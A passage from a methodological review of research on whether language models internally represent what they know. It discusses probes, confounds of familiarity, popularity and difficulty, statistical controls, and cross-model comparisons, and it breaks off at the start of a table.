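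Models often know some facts about an entity but not others, which provides plenty of material for this design. In *Factual Self-Awareness in Language Models*, Tamoyan, Dutta and Gurevych (2025) collected facts about footballers, films, cities and songs. Gemma 2 2B could recall at least one fact and failed on at least one other for 1,865 of their 3,669 entities. They trained probes on the last token of prompts such as "The city of birth for the player Youri Djorkaeff is" and reached an AUROC of 0.896. They also rejected several prompt templates that introduced spurious cues.

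But Tamoyan and colleagues did not compare known and forgotten facts within each entity, and their final data still contained input cues that helped predict the label. About 67% of the film questions were known, compared with 31% of the footballer questions. From their counts, a predictor given only the entity type would reach an AUROC of about 0.67. Their criterion for "known" was also loose. A fact counted as known if more tokens of the right answer were among the model's 500 most likely predictions than in the bottom 30% of its vocabulary. "Christopher" might well be in the top 500 for any film director, so a fact could be labeled known even if the model would answer incorrectly. A stricter test on the same entities would be easy to run, using labels based on the model's actual answers and measuring how often the probe scores an entity's known fact above its forgotten one.

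Comparing different answers to the same question gives the tightest match. Kirin did this with 73 pairs of reasoning attempts, and Gekhman and colleagues did it on a much larger scale. They sampled 1,000 answers to each of about 1,700 questions, had a language model grade them, and trained a linear probe on the answering model's activation after it had processed the question and a candidate answer. One question asked which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus that shares its model number with a BMW engine. The candidates included two right answers (Volvo and Volvo Buses) and four wrong ones (BMW, BMW Group, BMW engines and Stellantis), which makes eight pairs of a right and a wrong answer. Gemma 2 9B assigned the right answer a higher probability in three of the eight pairs, while the probe scored the right answer higher in all eight.

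Across three models and four relations, the probe always ranked more pairs correctly than any score based on the model's output probabilities, with an average relative improvement of 40%. Difficulty can't explain this because the question is fixed, but the probe now has access to the answer. It may detect that "Volvo Buses" fits what the model has stored about the B58. That fit is evidence about the model's knowledge state, but it doesn't require a separate representation of that state. The activation before the answer is the same for every sample, so this design can't test whether the model represents in advance that it knows the answer.

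It also needs a different baseline that sees both the question and the answer, since "Volvo" appears in the question. The training examples contained another shortcut. The right answers were the model's most likely ones, while the wrong answers came from sampling at high temperature, so a probe could partly learn to recognise likely text. The comparison with output probabilities helps to rule this out.

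### Familiarity with the name, or possession of the fact

Matching within entities is important because the best-known candidates for a monitoring representation are features of entities. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) used sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. In Gemma 2, they found some directions that were active almost only on entities the model knew, and others almost only on entities it didn't. An "unknown" direction responded to "Michael Joordan" and to a supposed Beatles song called "Turquoise Submarine".

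Strengthening the "unknown" direction made the chat version of Gemma 2 2B refuse almost every question about unknown entities and one about a well-known basketball player. Strengthening the "known" direction made it invent details about a player who doesn't exist.

Still, the directions can't show that the model has the particular fact it is asked for. Ferrando and colleagues counted an entity as known if the model got at least two of its attributes right, and unknown if it got none, so their labels describe entities rather than individual facts. They also read the activation at the last token of the name. A language model processes text from left to right, so in a prompt that begins "The movie Inception", the activation at "Inception" is the same whether the prompt then asks for the director or the release date.

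The directions could still represent how much the model knows about the entity overall, which would be a coarse kind of monitoring. But models know more about famous entities, and the experiment doesn't separate the amount known from fame. Another direction, found at the end of the question, separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.732. That direction can depend on the specific fact being asked about, but the questions weren't matched on popularity.

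A model can be familiar with an entity but lack the fact a question asks for. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a study of one of Anthropic's Claude models, found features for known entities that suppress a default refusal. A familiar name such as Andrej Karpathy's may activate these features even when the model lacks the fact.

Brzezinka measured the gap between familiarity and reliable knowledge in four Polish models of 1.5 to 11 billion parameters. Probes separated famous athletes from real but obscure ones almost perfectly in every model, with AUROCs of at least 0.998. But under strict grading, the smallest model described none of the 42 famous athletes correctly in all five attempts, and the largest described only 19. Among the famous athletes alone, probes for right versus wrong answers scored from 0.584 to 0.929 in the comparisons with at least eight athletes on each side,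 with no clear pattern. This is strong evidence that a probe can detect familiarity where reliable knowledge is missing, but 42 athletes are too few to show whether the models also represent reliable knowledge.

A second study, *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (Brzezinka, 2026), covered twelve models and 1,440 real entities in ten bands of popularity. Familiarity probes distinguished real entities from invented ones in every model family. Their scores tracked popularity in the two families adapted to Polish, with rank correlations of 0.28 to 0.57, but hardly did so in Gemma-4 and Qwen3, where the highest correlation was 0.11. A probe trained to recognise invented names may therefore not be a good measure of popularity either, in which case controlling for its score would not control for popularity. Adding or subtracting the familiarity direction in Gemma-4-12B could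 raise refusals about well-known entities from 24% to 100% and cut refusals about unknown ones from 73% to zero.

### When popularity stops separating right from wrong

If probes mostly detect familiarity, they should do poorly on wrong answers about familiar subjects. Cheang and colleagues tested this by sorting wrong answers according to how the model produced them. They blocked the model's attention from the subject's name to later tokens and measured how much the predicted answer changed, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures the difference between two probability distributions. They called a wrong answer an "associated" hallucination if this change was larger than the average for right answers, meaning that the model had drawn on what it associates with the subject, as when it says that Barack Obama was born in Chicago. They called the other wrong answers "unassociated".

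For LLaMA-3-8B, this gave 3,506 right answers, 1,406 associated hallucinations and 7,381 unassociated ones. The type of answer was closely related to the subject's popularity, measured by page views. In the least popular of three groups of subjects, 5% of answers were right, 1% were associated hallucinations and 94% were unassociated ones. In the most popular group, the shares were 52%, 14% and 34%.

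The team then trained detectors to separate right answers from each type of hallucination:

| Predictor (LLaMA-3-8B, AUROC) | Right vs associated | Right vs unassociated |
|---|---|---|
| Activation at the subject's name | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Attention to the subject | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Activation at the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Page views alone | 0.48 | 0.87 |

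Page views alone predicted unassociated hallucinations nearly as well as the probes did, without any access to the model. On associated hallucinations, page views were useless and the probes were much weaker. A study that mixes the two types will therefore report a good AUROC in large part because some of its subjects are obscure.

However, Cheang and colleagues selected the associated hallucinations by their dependence on the subject, and the similar popularity was a by-product, not deliberate matching. This selection itself makes detection harder, because it picks out the wrong answers that the model produced in the way most similar to how it produces right ones. Under the d′ conversion from the previous section and its doubtful assumption of independence, removing the contribution of page views would lower the last-token probe's 0.93 only to about 0.83. Popularity alone therefore probably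 doesn't explain the fall to 0.69.

The remaining 0.69 is not a reliable measure of self-monitoring either, because a probe could reach it by reading how strongly the model draws on the subject, without any information about whether the answer is right. Every associated hallucination depends on the subject more strongly than the average right answer does, while many right answers fall below that average. If half of the right answers fall below it, and associated hallucinations otherwise resemble the upper half, the strength of the dependence alone would give an AUROC of 0.75.

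A properly matched version would compare right and wrong answers about equally popular subjects, whatever caused the errors. It would be best to start with the most popular subjects, since answers about them are split almost evenly between right and wrong.

### How matched sets fail

Matching controls only for measured variables, and only as accurately as they are measured. Page views are a noisy proxy for how often a fact appears in the training data. Among questions with equal page views, the ones the model knows will tend to be those whose facts appeared more often, since that is partly why it knows them. Matching on page views therefore leaves the known questions with a higher true frequency on average. A probe can pick up this difference even when page views and every text baseline score exactly 0.5, so a baseline of 0.5 is necessary for a good match but not sufficient. Controlling for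 popularity with partial correlation has the same weakness.

A model can answer a question correctly by guessing. It may say that Astrid Lindgren was born in Sweden only because her name sounds Swedish. Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024), in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, examined 1,209 facts from the CounterFact dataset that researchers had treated as known to GPT-2 XL because it completed them correctly. They judged that 510 of these completions probably relied on such shortcuts, and that 365 concerned facts too obscure for the model to have memorised. If many questions labelled as known are merely guessable, a probe meant to detect knowledge can succeed by recognising informative names instead.

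Repeated sampling removes lucky guesses but not systematic ones. Saynova and colleagues also gave GPT-2 XL prompts about invented subjects, so it could only guess, and collected 8,352 examples in which the same answer stayed among its top three predictions across at least five paraphrases. To catch such guesses, they filtered out answers that overlap with the subject's name, that the name suggests, or that the model tends to give whoever the subject is. Choosing relations whose answers are hard to guess also helps exclude them.

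The unknown set has the opposite problem, because a model can answer wrongly and still know the answer. Gekhman and colleagues found that in 9% of questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one, although the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) asked models which of two similar scientists fitted a description. The models often chose the wrong one even when they could answer separate questions about the relevant facts. If a model does represent that it knows such a fact, labelling by correctness will count a correct "known" signal as an error.

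Matching also discards data, and small studies can produce high scores by chance. Brzezinka shuffled the labels of 84 athletes and repeated the whole analysis, including the choice of the best layer. In one shuffle out of twenty, the best probe scored at least 0.72 to 0.74, depending on the model. Even with the layer fixed in advance, a test set needs roughly 130 questions in each class for an 80% chance of detecting a true AUROC of 0.60, and about 520 for 0.55. One might expect effects this small once familiarity no longer helps the probe. Widening the popularity range provides more questions only if there are enough known obscure facts and unknown famous ones to pair up.

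Grading errors also matter most for those unusual questions. Suppose a grader accepts 2% of wrong answers. In the most popular group of Cheang and colleagues' subjects, where 52% of answers were marked right, about 2% of the answers marked right would actually be wrong. In the least popular group, where only 5% were marked right, 39% of them would be wrong. A matched set depends on those rare successes, so it will contain a much higher proportion of errors than the data it came from. People should therefore check a sample of the grades after matching, separately for known and unknown questions.

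The grading rule can change many of the labels even when the model stays the same. When Brzezinka replaced the strict grader with one that tolerated harmless omissions and answers cut off by the length limit, the number of athletes that the largest model described correctly every time rose from 19 to 33 out of 42.

Cacioli (2026) had to withdraw a main finding of *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* because of a grading error. The study covered four models and 224,000 answers to trivia and search questions. It measured how much of the uncertainty about whether an answer was right could be removed by looking at the probability the model gave to the answer's tokens. Earlier versions reported a perfect inverse relationship on TriviaQA between a model's accuracy and how informative its confidence was. But the automatic grader compared whole answers with a list of accepted ones, so it often rejected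 right answers that were part of a longer sentence. A comparison with 1,200 human judgements showed that it had rejected 53% of one model's right answers and 26% of another's.

In July, Cacioli changed the grader to mark an answer correct if it contained an accepted answer. Measured accuracy rose by 2.7 to 13.3 percentage points across the models. Mistral's confidence had been the most informative of the four models' but now ranked third. The rank correlation between accuracy and informativeness weakened from −1.00 to −0.80 on TriviaQA and was 0.00 on the second dataset, Natural Questions. With only four models, 4 of the 24 possible orderings give a correlation of −0.80 or lower, so even the TriviaQA result could easily be chance.

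## Regressing out frequency and difficulty

Statistical control uses regression to subtract the influence of measured properties, called *covariates*, such as how often people write about a fact. It keeps all the questions, whereas matching discards those without a close partner. If the probe's score still predicts correctness afterward, the covariates, as measured, don't fully explain its success. But regression removes only what the covariates capture. With the wrong covariates, it can also remove the internal state the researcher is looking for.

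### Measures of frequency

Page views measure how famous a subject is, which is only loosely related to how often a particular fact about it appears in text. Co-occurrence, the number of documents that mention both the subject and the right answer, is a closer measure. Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Popular but Wrong*, compared co-occurrence with fame on questions about who directed a film, who performed a song and where a basketball player was born. They measured the subject's and the answer's popularity by how many Wikipedia language editions cover each, and co-occurrence by how many Wikipedia articles mention both. They then calculated each measure's partial correlation with accuracy, the correlation that remains when the other two measures are held constant.

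| Questions | Co-occurrence | Popularity of subject | Popularity of answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film directors (six models) | 0.083 to 0.347 | 0.094 to 0.319 | −0.041 to −0.005 |
| Song performers (six models) | 0.213 to 0.391 | 0.010 to 0.231 | −0.028 to 0.186 |
| Players' birthplaces (three models) | 0.073 to 0.245 | 0.000 to 0.219 | 0.175 to 0.321 |

Co-occurrence had the strongest correlation in 11 of the 15 combinations of model and dataset. But the subject's popularity kept a sizeable correlation of its own on films, so co-occurrence doesn't replace it. For birthplaces, the popularity of the answer mattered most in two of the three models, probably because the models had default guesses. Only 13% of ChatGPT's wrong birthplaces were distinct, because it kept naming the same well-known cities. Answer popularity is therefore worth including for relations with few possible answers.

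All three measures use the reference answer or the question, so they would be the same for any model. Ni and colleagues also counted how often the subject co-occurs with the model's own answer, but that count is a poor control. Across the five open models, the median count for film answers was 0 or 1 articles when the answer was wrong and 11 to 24 when it was right. With a suitable cut-off, the count alone correctly classified 87.6% of film answers as right or wrong. Using it amounts to looking the answer up in Wikipedia, so controlling for it is nearly the same as controlling for correctness, which leaves a probe little to predict.

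Wikipedia is only a stand-in for the training data. Zhang, Gotti and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection*, avoided this problem by studying the RedPajama models, whose training corpus of 1.3 trillion tokens is public. They counted how often runs of one to five tokens from each question appear in that corpus. On open-domain questions, the counts predicted correctness with an AUROC of only about 0.6.

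This is a weak result for exact counts from the real corpus, likely because the counts were of words and short phrases rather than of how often a question's subject appears with its answer. One example question asks which two authors were responsible for the *Communist Manifesto*. The word "Manifesto" occurs about 1.6 million times in the corpus and "for the Communist" about 56,000 times, but neither number measures how often the book appears alongside Marx and Engels. The counts also added little predictive value beyond the probability that the model gave its own answer. On TriviaQA, adding them raised the accuracy of a small decision tree from 0.773 to 0.781, a gain smaller than the variation between random seeds.

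The best covariate would be how often the subject and the right answer appear together in the model's training corpus. If the corpus is private, their co-occurrence in Wikipedia, along with the subject's popularity, is a reasonable substitute. The counts should be log-transformed, since going from 1 mention to 10 surely matters more than going from 1,001 to 1,010.

### Measures of difficulty

Frequency explains little about why one algebra problem is harder than another. A researcher needs results from many people or other models to estimate that difference in difficulty.

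Item response theory estimates difficulty from people's results while allowing for how able each person is. In its simplest form, a person of ability a answers a question of difficulty b correctly with probability

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))

and the values of a and b are those that best fit everyone's results. This matters when stronger students attempt harder questions, because a raw error rate would then make those questions look too easy.

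However, people and models may find different questions hard. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* used about 4,000 problems from American mathematics competitions, with difficulties estimated from secondary school students' results. The probes predicted human difficulty much better than they predicted the model's own success rate. Noise in the success rates explains little of this gap for the two Qwen2.5-Math models, which attempted each problem 50 times, giving a standard error of at most 0.07. The probes' rank correlation with those rates was still only 0.64, compared with 0.85 and 0.87 for human difficulty.

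For GPT-OSS-20B, a model with adjustable reasoning effort, the correlation between the probe's predictions and the model's own success rate fell from 0.58 at low effort to 0.50 at medium and 0.40 at high. The predictions' correlation with human difficulty also fell, from about 0.65 to 0.45. The team argues that a model that reasons for longer solves more of the problems people find hard, so difficulty for the model becomes less related to difficulty for people. But a predictor that saw only the words of each problem declined in the same way, from 0.42 to 0.25, which suggests that the success rates themselves became harder to predict. With only five attempts per problem, a model that solves most problems will have many tied at five out of five, leaving fewer differences in success rate to predict.

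The team concludes that models represent a model-specific kind of difficulty. Their evidence shows that this difficulty differs from human difficulty, but it could still be common to language models in general. Controlling only for human difficulty does not rule this out.

Bao, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?*, measure difficulty for models instead. For a pool M of models, the difficulty of question q when studying model m is the share of the other models that get it wrong:

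D₋ₘ(q) = (number of models in M, other than m, that miss q) / (|M| − 1)

Leaving out m is essential. If m were included in a pool of eight models, its mistake would raise the measured difficulty by one eighth, and controlling for difficulty would subtract part of the correctness label.

With all eight models included, this error rate had a rank correlation with human difficulty of 0.354 on HARP, a set of competition problems, and 0.535 on the problems used in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*. Bao and colleagues also split the pool into two groups of four models, whose difficulty rankings correlated at 0.519 and 0.849 on the two sets. The Spearman–Brown formula, 2r/(1 + r), converts these into reliabilities of about 0.68 and 0.92 for the full pool, where *reliability* is the share of a measure's variance that reflects the true quantity rather than noise. Correcting for this noise would raise the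 correlations with human difficulty only to about 0.43 and 0.56. Human and model difficulty are therefore substantially different covariates, and it makes sense to include both when both are available.

The choice of models in the pool also matters. Bao and colleagues' pool contains two Gemma 3 models and two models built on a 70-billion-parameter Llama. If one Gemma model is left out, its sibling remains in the pool, and the two probably learned and missed many of the same facts. Controlling for the sibling's errors therefore removes some knowledge specific to the Gemma family, but dropping the sibling makes the measure noisier. External probes raise the same problem because they also require choosing another model. The simplest approach is to report results with and without the siblings.

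### Four ways to adjust

Let S be the probe's score on questions it wasn't trained on, C the correctness label and D the covariate. The *partial correlation* between S and C is

r_SC·D = (r_SC − r_SD · r_CD) / √((1 − r_SD²)(1 − r_CD²))

The numerator is the correlation between score and correctness minus the part due to D's correlation with both. Ni and colleagues use a version that handles several covariates and doesn't assume the raw values are linearly related. They convert every variable to ranks, regress both variables of interest on the covariates, and correlate the residuals.

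*Incremental R²* measures how much better a regression predicts an outcome when it has the activations h as well as the covariates:

ΔR² = R²(D, h) − R²(D)

ΔR² is a share of all the variance in the outcome. If the covariates already explain 80% of it (R²(D) = 0.80), ΔR² can't exceed 0.20 even if the activations explain everything else, so one should always report R²(D) as well. Dividing ΔR² by 1 − R²(D) gives the share of the remaining variance that the activations explain.

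*Conditional probing*, Hewitt and colleagues' method, does the same for a yes-or-no label such as correctness. It measures how much adding the activations improves prediction over the covariates alone. In RoBERTa, an early language model, information about parts of speech had seemed to fade in the later layers. When Hewitt and colleagues conditioned on the input embeddings, they found that only the information already available in those embeddings faded.

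*Confounds in neuroimaging*, which deals with predicting traits from brain scans, warns against giving a decoder the confounds as features, since it could then use them to make its predictions. That is a good reason not to report the joint probe's score on its own. A probe given only the covariates gets the same benefit from them, so conditional probing removes that benefit by subtracting this probe's score from the joint probe's.

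Regressing out frequency and difficulty requires a good model of these covariates. If accuracy rises with frequency and then levels off, a linear probe with only log frequency can't reproduce the curve. If the activations can, they will seem to contain information beyond frequency. Dividing frequency into bands, each with its own coefficient, largely solves this. Regularisation, which shrinks a probe's coefficients to prevent overfitting, may also shrink those of the few covariates too much when they are fitted alongside thousands of activation values. Exempting the covariates from the penalty prevents this.

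*Linear erasure* changes the activations instead. *LEACE* (2023) gives the smallest change that leaves them uncorrelated with the covariates:

h′ = h − Σ_hD Σ_DD⁺ (D − E[D])

Here Σ_hD contains the covariances between activations and covariates, Σ_DD contains those among the covariates, and ⁺ marks the pseudoinverse, a generalised matrix inverse. The formula regresses each number in the activation on the covariates, keeps the residual, and adds back the original average. One then trains a new probe to predict correctness from h′. This version requires the covariates for every test question, whereas the standard version does not, because it uses the training questions to find which direction to remove.

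Erasure is useful for checking whether a linear probe needs the covariate, but it leaves non-linear traces that a more flexible probe can use. Another gap, noted in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026), is that equal averages don't guarantee an uninformative AUROC. For example, suppose a score is always 0 for obscure subjects, while for famous ones it is −1 three-quarters of the time and 3 otherwise. Both averages are 0, but the obscure subject has the higher score in 75% of pairs. It is worth testing directly whether h′ still predicts frequency.

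All these methods must estimate their coefficients from the training questions alone. A regression on the full dataset makes the residual activations exactly uncorrelated with difficulty across all the questions, so if they happen to correlate positively with difficulty in the training set, they will tend to correlate negatively with it in the test set. A probe that learns the training correlation will then make systematic mistakes on the test questions, and its AUROC can fall below 0.5. Such chance correlations are easy to find with thousands of activation values and a few hundred questions.

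Brain researchers handle this with cross-validated confound regression. *Family lexicon*, for instance, compared brain responses to the names of people the participants knew personally. The researchers couldn't match the names for length in advance, so within each training set they fitted a regression from name length to the brain data. They then used the same coefficients to compute residuals for both the training and test items. The same method works for activations, with frequency and difficulty in place of name length.

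### Noisy covariates leave difficulty behind

Even a perfectly executed regression can leave much of the difficulty in the data. Suppose the probe's score and the model's correctness each have a correlation of −0.6 with true difficulty and are otherwise unrelated. The probe then measures only difficulty, but its score still has a correlation of (−0.6) × (−0.6) = 0.36 with correctness. Controlling for true difficulty reduces this correlation to zero, as it should.

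Now suppose the measured difficulty has a reliability of 0.7. Noise multiplies both of its correlations by √0.7, so their product falls from 0.36 to 0.252. The partial correlation is then

(0.36 − 0.252) / (1 − 0.252) ≈ 0.14

With 2,000 questions, this correlation is 6.5 standard errors from zero. If half of the answers are right, it is equivalent to an AUROC of roughly 0.58. A researcher would report that the probe predicts correctness after controlling for difficulty, with a tiny p-value, and the natural conclusion about self-monitoring would be wrong.

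| Reliability of measured difficulty | Partial correlation that remains | Standard errors from zero, with 2,000 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 2.4 |
| 0.7 | 0.14 | 6.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.22 | 10.1 |
| 0.3 | 0.28 | 13.2 |

The third row is not a pessimistic case. Bao and colleagues' eight-model pool had a reliability of about 0.68 on HARP.

*Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think* (Westfall and Yarkoni, 2016) illustrates the same error with ice cream sales and swimming pool drownings, both of which rise in hot weather. In a simulation of 120 days, the two had a correlation of 0.49. Controlling for the recorded temperature reduced it to −0.02, but controlling for people's ratings of how hot it felt, which had a reliability of 0.40, reduced it only to 0.33. Across 10,000 repetitions of the simulation, ice cream sales appeared to predict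 drownings "over and above" heat 92% of the time.

Adding questions reduces the random error in the partial correlation but not the bias, so a researcher with more data becomes more confident in a false result. With only 100 questions, the correlation in the example above would be 1.4 standard errors from zero, and the researcher would probably draw no conclusion.

If one knows the reliability ρ, one can correct for it. With Z as the measured covariate, the corrected partial correlation is

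(ρ · r_SC − r_SZ · r_CZ) / √((ρ − r_SZ²)(ρ − r_CZ²))

which is zero in the example. Westfall and Yarkoni recommend structural equation models, which extend this idea by treating several noisy measures as signs of one underlying quantity. Human difficulty and other models' error rates could serve as two such measures, although the low correlations between them suggest that they reflect partly different things.

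The trouble is that ρ is often unknown. Comparing two halves of a pool of models reveals random noise, but it can't reveal that the whole pool measures the wrong thing. Page views are an extreme case. Two people who download the same month's figures will get identical numbers, so the measure looks perfectly reliable, yet it may be a poor guide to how often a fact appeared in training. Instead of assuming a value, a researcher can work out how low ρ would have to be to explain the result away. Setting the numerator to zero gives

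ρ* = r_SZ · r_CZ / r_SC

Here ρ* is 0.70, so the finding depends on the covariate being better than that. If ρ* were 0.2, only a very poor covariate could account for the result.

### Adjustments can also remove knowledge

The opposite mistake is to control for a variable so closely tied to the knowledge state that the adjustment removes the knowledge signal too. Frequency is a confound, but it also helps cause knowledge. Token probability, the probability the model assigns to its own answer, is a consequence of knowledge, since a model that firmly knows the answer will usually give it a high probability.

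Suppose that a probe reads only the knowledge state. Its score and the model's correctness each correlate with that state at 0.7, so they correlate with each other at 0.49. If frequency correlates with the knowledge state at 0.8, and affects the score and correctness only through it, controlling for frequency cuts the 0.49 to 0.26. Controlling instead for a token probability that correlates with the knowledge state at 0.9 cuts it to 0.15.

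This is almost the same as the 0.14 from the noisy example, where the probe detected only difficulty. A probe that detects only difficulty and one that detects only the model's knowledge can therefore both give a partial correlation of about 0.15, and more data won't tell them apart. *Adjusting for covariates representing potential confounders, mediators, or competing predictors* explains that the correlations and the statistical test are the same whether a covariate is a shared cause or a step between cause and effect. Researchers have to decide which it is from what they know about how the data arose.

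Controlling for frequency is still needed, because frequency is a very plausible explanation of most probes' success. If a probe still works after a good control, it distinguishes facts that this model happened to learn from equally common ones that it didn't. If it stops working, the result is less conclusive, because frequency and knowledge may have been too closely related in that dataset. A better test would use questions with more varied outcomes at each level of frequency.

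Token probability doesn't belong among the controls for difficulty. Including it answers a separate question, whether the activations contain information about correctness that the model's output doesn't already reveal. The same is true of other measures of a model's uncertainty. Bao and colleagues asked models each problem in seven different wordings and measured how often the answers disagreed. This inconsistency mixes difficulty with the model's knowledge state, so removing it removes some of both. It had average correlations of 0.53 to 0.56 with other models' error rates. The correlations were still 0.42 to 0.55 among the problems a model answered correctly, but a model may know the answers to hard problems less firmly even when it gets them right.

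### Delegation games

Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, applied partial correlation to models' behaviour. In his Delegate Game, a model can answer each question itself or pass it to a teammate whose past results it has seen. The goal is to maximise the team's correct answers, so a model that can identify which questions it can answer should keep those and pass on the rest. Ackerman tested 17 models on graduate-level science questions and obscure factual ones, each in a multiple-choice and a short-answer version. He first asked each model the same questions without the option to delegate, to find out which ones it could answer.

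He then calculated the partial correlation between earlier correctness and the decision to answer. The controls were the question's length, its share of non-alphabetic characters, and the labels that came with each dataset (field and human-rated difficulty for the science questions, topic and answer type for the factual ones). For models whose token probabilities are available, he also controlled for the model's own estimate of how many college-educated people would know the answer.

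Many models had significant partial correlations, but the highest was only about 0.3, and few models succeeded on all four sets of questions. Correctness is a crude measure of how sure a model was, so Ackerman also used the entropy of its earlier answer, which is high when the model spreads its probability over several options. With entropy, the correlations reached nearly 0.5.

The difficulty cues often predicted delegation at least as well as correctness or entropy did. Some of these cues misled the models, since nearly 30% of those that significantly predicted delegation were associated with *higher* accuracy. For example, several models delegated more when a factual question asked for a number, although they did better than average on those questions. This is good evidence that they were relying on a general idea of what is hard, because using their own knowledge would have led them to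 delegate those questions less. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised its team's accuracy above that of the better teammate, by 5.4 percentage points on science and 8.6 on facts.

The remaining correlations are harder to interpret. Ackerman's controls don't include how often each fact appears in text, and their only measure of a fact's obscurity is the model's own estimate, which some models couldn't supply. The table above shows that when difficulty is poorly measured, a partial correlation of 0.2 or more can remain without any self-monitoring. Ackerman says it is hard to be certain that he eliminated the surface cues. Given his results, difficulty cues probably drive much of the delegation, but it is unclear how much of the rest comes from monitoring.

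### Verbal confidence

*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) relies on incremental R² to test whether a model's confidence rating merely repeats the token probability of its answer. The researchers had Gemma 3 27B answer trivia questions, then showed it each question with its answer and asked it to rate its confidence from "No chance" to "Almost certain".

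The log-probabilities of the answer's tokens explained little of the variance in the model's ratings. Their average explained 4.9% for ratings the model gave in the same run as its answers, and 8.4% for ratings from the later run. Six summaries of the log-probabilities, including the lowest and the first token's, together explained 10.0%. Adding the activation at the line break just after the answer raised the total by 38 percentage points at the best layer. The size of this gain depends on the regression's settings, since a different penalty gave an R² of about 0.75 at the same position.

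The activations here explain the model's confidence rating, which is different from whether its answer is right. The average log-probability separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.75, compared with 0.71 for the rating. The activations could therefore contain a lot of information about the model's stated confidence without containing any extra information about whether its answer is right.

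Kumaran and colleagues then tested whether the model uses these activations. Adding a "high confidence" direction at the line break raised the ratings, and subtracting it lowered them, with the largest effects at layers 21 to 25. The same change at the next token did not. They also replaced the answer's embeddings with averages, which lowered confidence to the lowest class. Restoring the original activation at layer 25 recovered 24.3% of the lost confidence when done only at the line break, compared with −1.4% at the next token. Finally, they copied the line-break activation from one question to another. Copying from a low-confidence question to a high-confidence one lowered the rating, and copying in the other direction raised it. Both effects went beyond the disruption caused by swaps between questions of similar confidence.

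These experiments show that the activation at the line break helps determine the rating. The team interprets this activation as an evaluation of how well the answer fits the question. The rating depends on the answer and not just on the question's difficulty, since it collapsed when they removed the answer and left the question intact. But the model could still be rating how familiar the pairing of question and answer is. Ni and colleagues found that even among wrong answers about songs, models gave higher probabilities to answers that co-occur more often with the subject, with partial correlations of 0.14 to 0.66.

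A representation of familiarity would pass all of the tests. It would explain variance that token probabilities don't, steering it would change the rating, and moving it from an obscure question to a famous one would lower the famous question's rating. Kumaran and colleagues matched the swapped questions by length but not by frequency or difficulty. A stronger version of these tests would add co-occurrence and other models' error rates to the regression, and swap activations only between questions matched on both.

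## Comparing different models on the same questions

Matching and regression depend on accurate measures of frequency and difficulty. Comparing two models on the same questions needs no such measures, because each question is equally obscure for both models. Models trained on different data learn different facts, so each can answer some questions that the other misses. If a model's activations contain information about its own knowledge state, they should predict its successes better than another model's activations do.

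The comparison trains two probes to predict whether a target model answers each question correctly. A *self-probe* reads the target's own activations, and an *external probe* reads another model's activations on the same questions. Because both train on the target's correctness labels, both can learn, for example, that the target is weak in history. Any advantage of the self-probe must therefore come from information that is easier to extract from the target's activations than from the other model's. That information could be the target's knowledge state, or only a better estimate of how hard each question is.

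### An early test with two training sets

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, ran an early version of this test at the AI company Anthropic. They used two models with 12 billion parameters and the same architecture. Model A had trained on four repetitions of a high-quality dataset, while model B had trained on one copy of it mixed with a larger amount of lower-quality web text. The team then fine-tuned each model to estimate P(IK), the probability that it knows the answer to a question. (Strictly speaking, this isn't a probe, because fine-tuning changes the model.)

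A alone answered 650 of the TriviaQA test questions correctly, and B alone answered 826. A's average P(IK) was 46.3% on the questions only it got right and 40.8% on those only B got right. B's average was 47.7% on the questions only it got right and 40.9% on those only A got right. If both models were only estimating a shared difficulty, they would give higher ratings to the same group of questions, so shared difficulty can't explain this pattern. But each model was trained on its own record, so A might only have learned which topics it tends to get wrong.

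To deal with this, the team also fine-tuned both models on both records. The starting model made almost no difference when predicting A's successes, with an AUROC of 0.8633 from A and 0.8631 from B. For predicting B's successes, B was the better starting point, with 0.8717 against 0.8460. The team called these results mixed but encouraging. *self awareness taxonomy and eval suite proposal*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes them as a case where one model appears to introspect and the other doesn't.

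### The reciprocal test

There is another way to get the same numbers. B may simply encode questions better than A does, perhaps because it trained on more varied text. Suppose that each model has an advantage s in predicting itself, and that B's activations are better than A's by an amount q for predicting any model's successes. If U(B→A) is the AUROC for predicting A's correctness from B, then

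U(A→A) − U(B→A) = s − q

U(B→B) − U(A→B) = s + q

The average of these two differences is s, and half the gap between them is q. For Kadavath and colleagues' models, s and q are both 0.013. Two models would therefore give exactly this result if they had the same small self-advantage and one encoded questions slightly better.

The *reciprocal test* requires both differences to be positive, so each model has to predict itself better than the other model can. If one model is merely better at encoding questions, it will predict both models better, and the pair will fail the test. A pair with a real self-advantage will also fail whenever q is larger than s. The average is more sensitive, but it assumes that gains in AUROC are additive, which is reasonable only when all the scores are close together.

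### Fine-tuned predictors of other models

Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, ran the same kind of comparison on newer models and concluded that a model generally predicts its own correctness no better than an unrelated model can. They fine-tuned each predictor on roughly 10,000 MMLU exam questions and tested it on about 3,500 more. In the version most relevant here, the predictor saw the question and the target model's name, but not the target's answer.

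Some of their evidence is weaker than it looks. Llama3-70B predicted its own successes with an accuracy of 77.6%, and Qwen2.5-72B predicted them with 78.2%. But Llama3-70B answers about 78.3% of MMLU questions correctly, so a predictor that always forecast success would do just as well. The AUROCs are more informative, and they allow the calculation of s for three pairs of models:

| Models A and B | A predicts A | B predicts A | B predicts B | A predicts B | Self-advantage s |
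|---|---|---|---|---|---|
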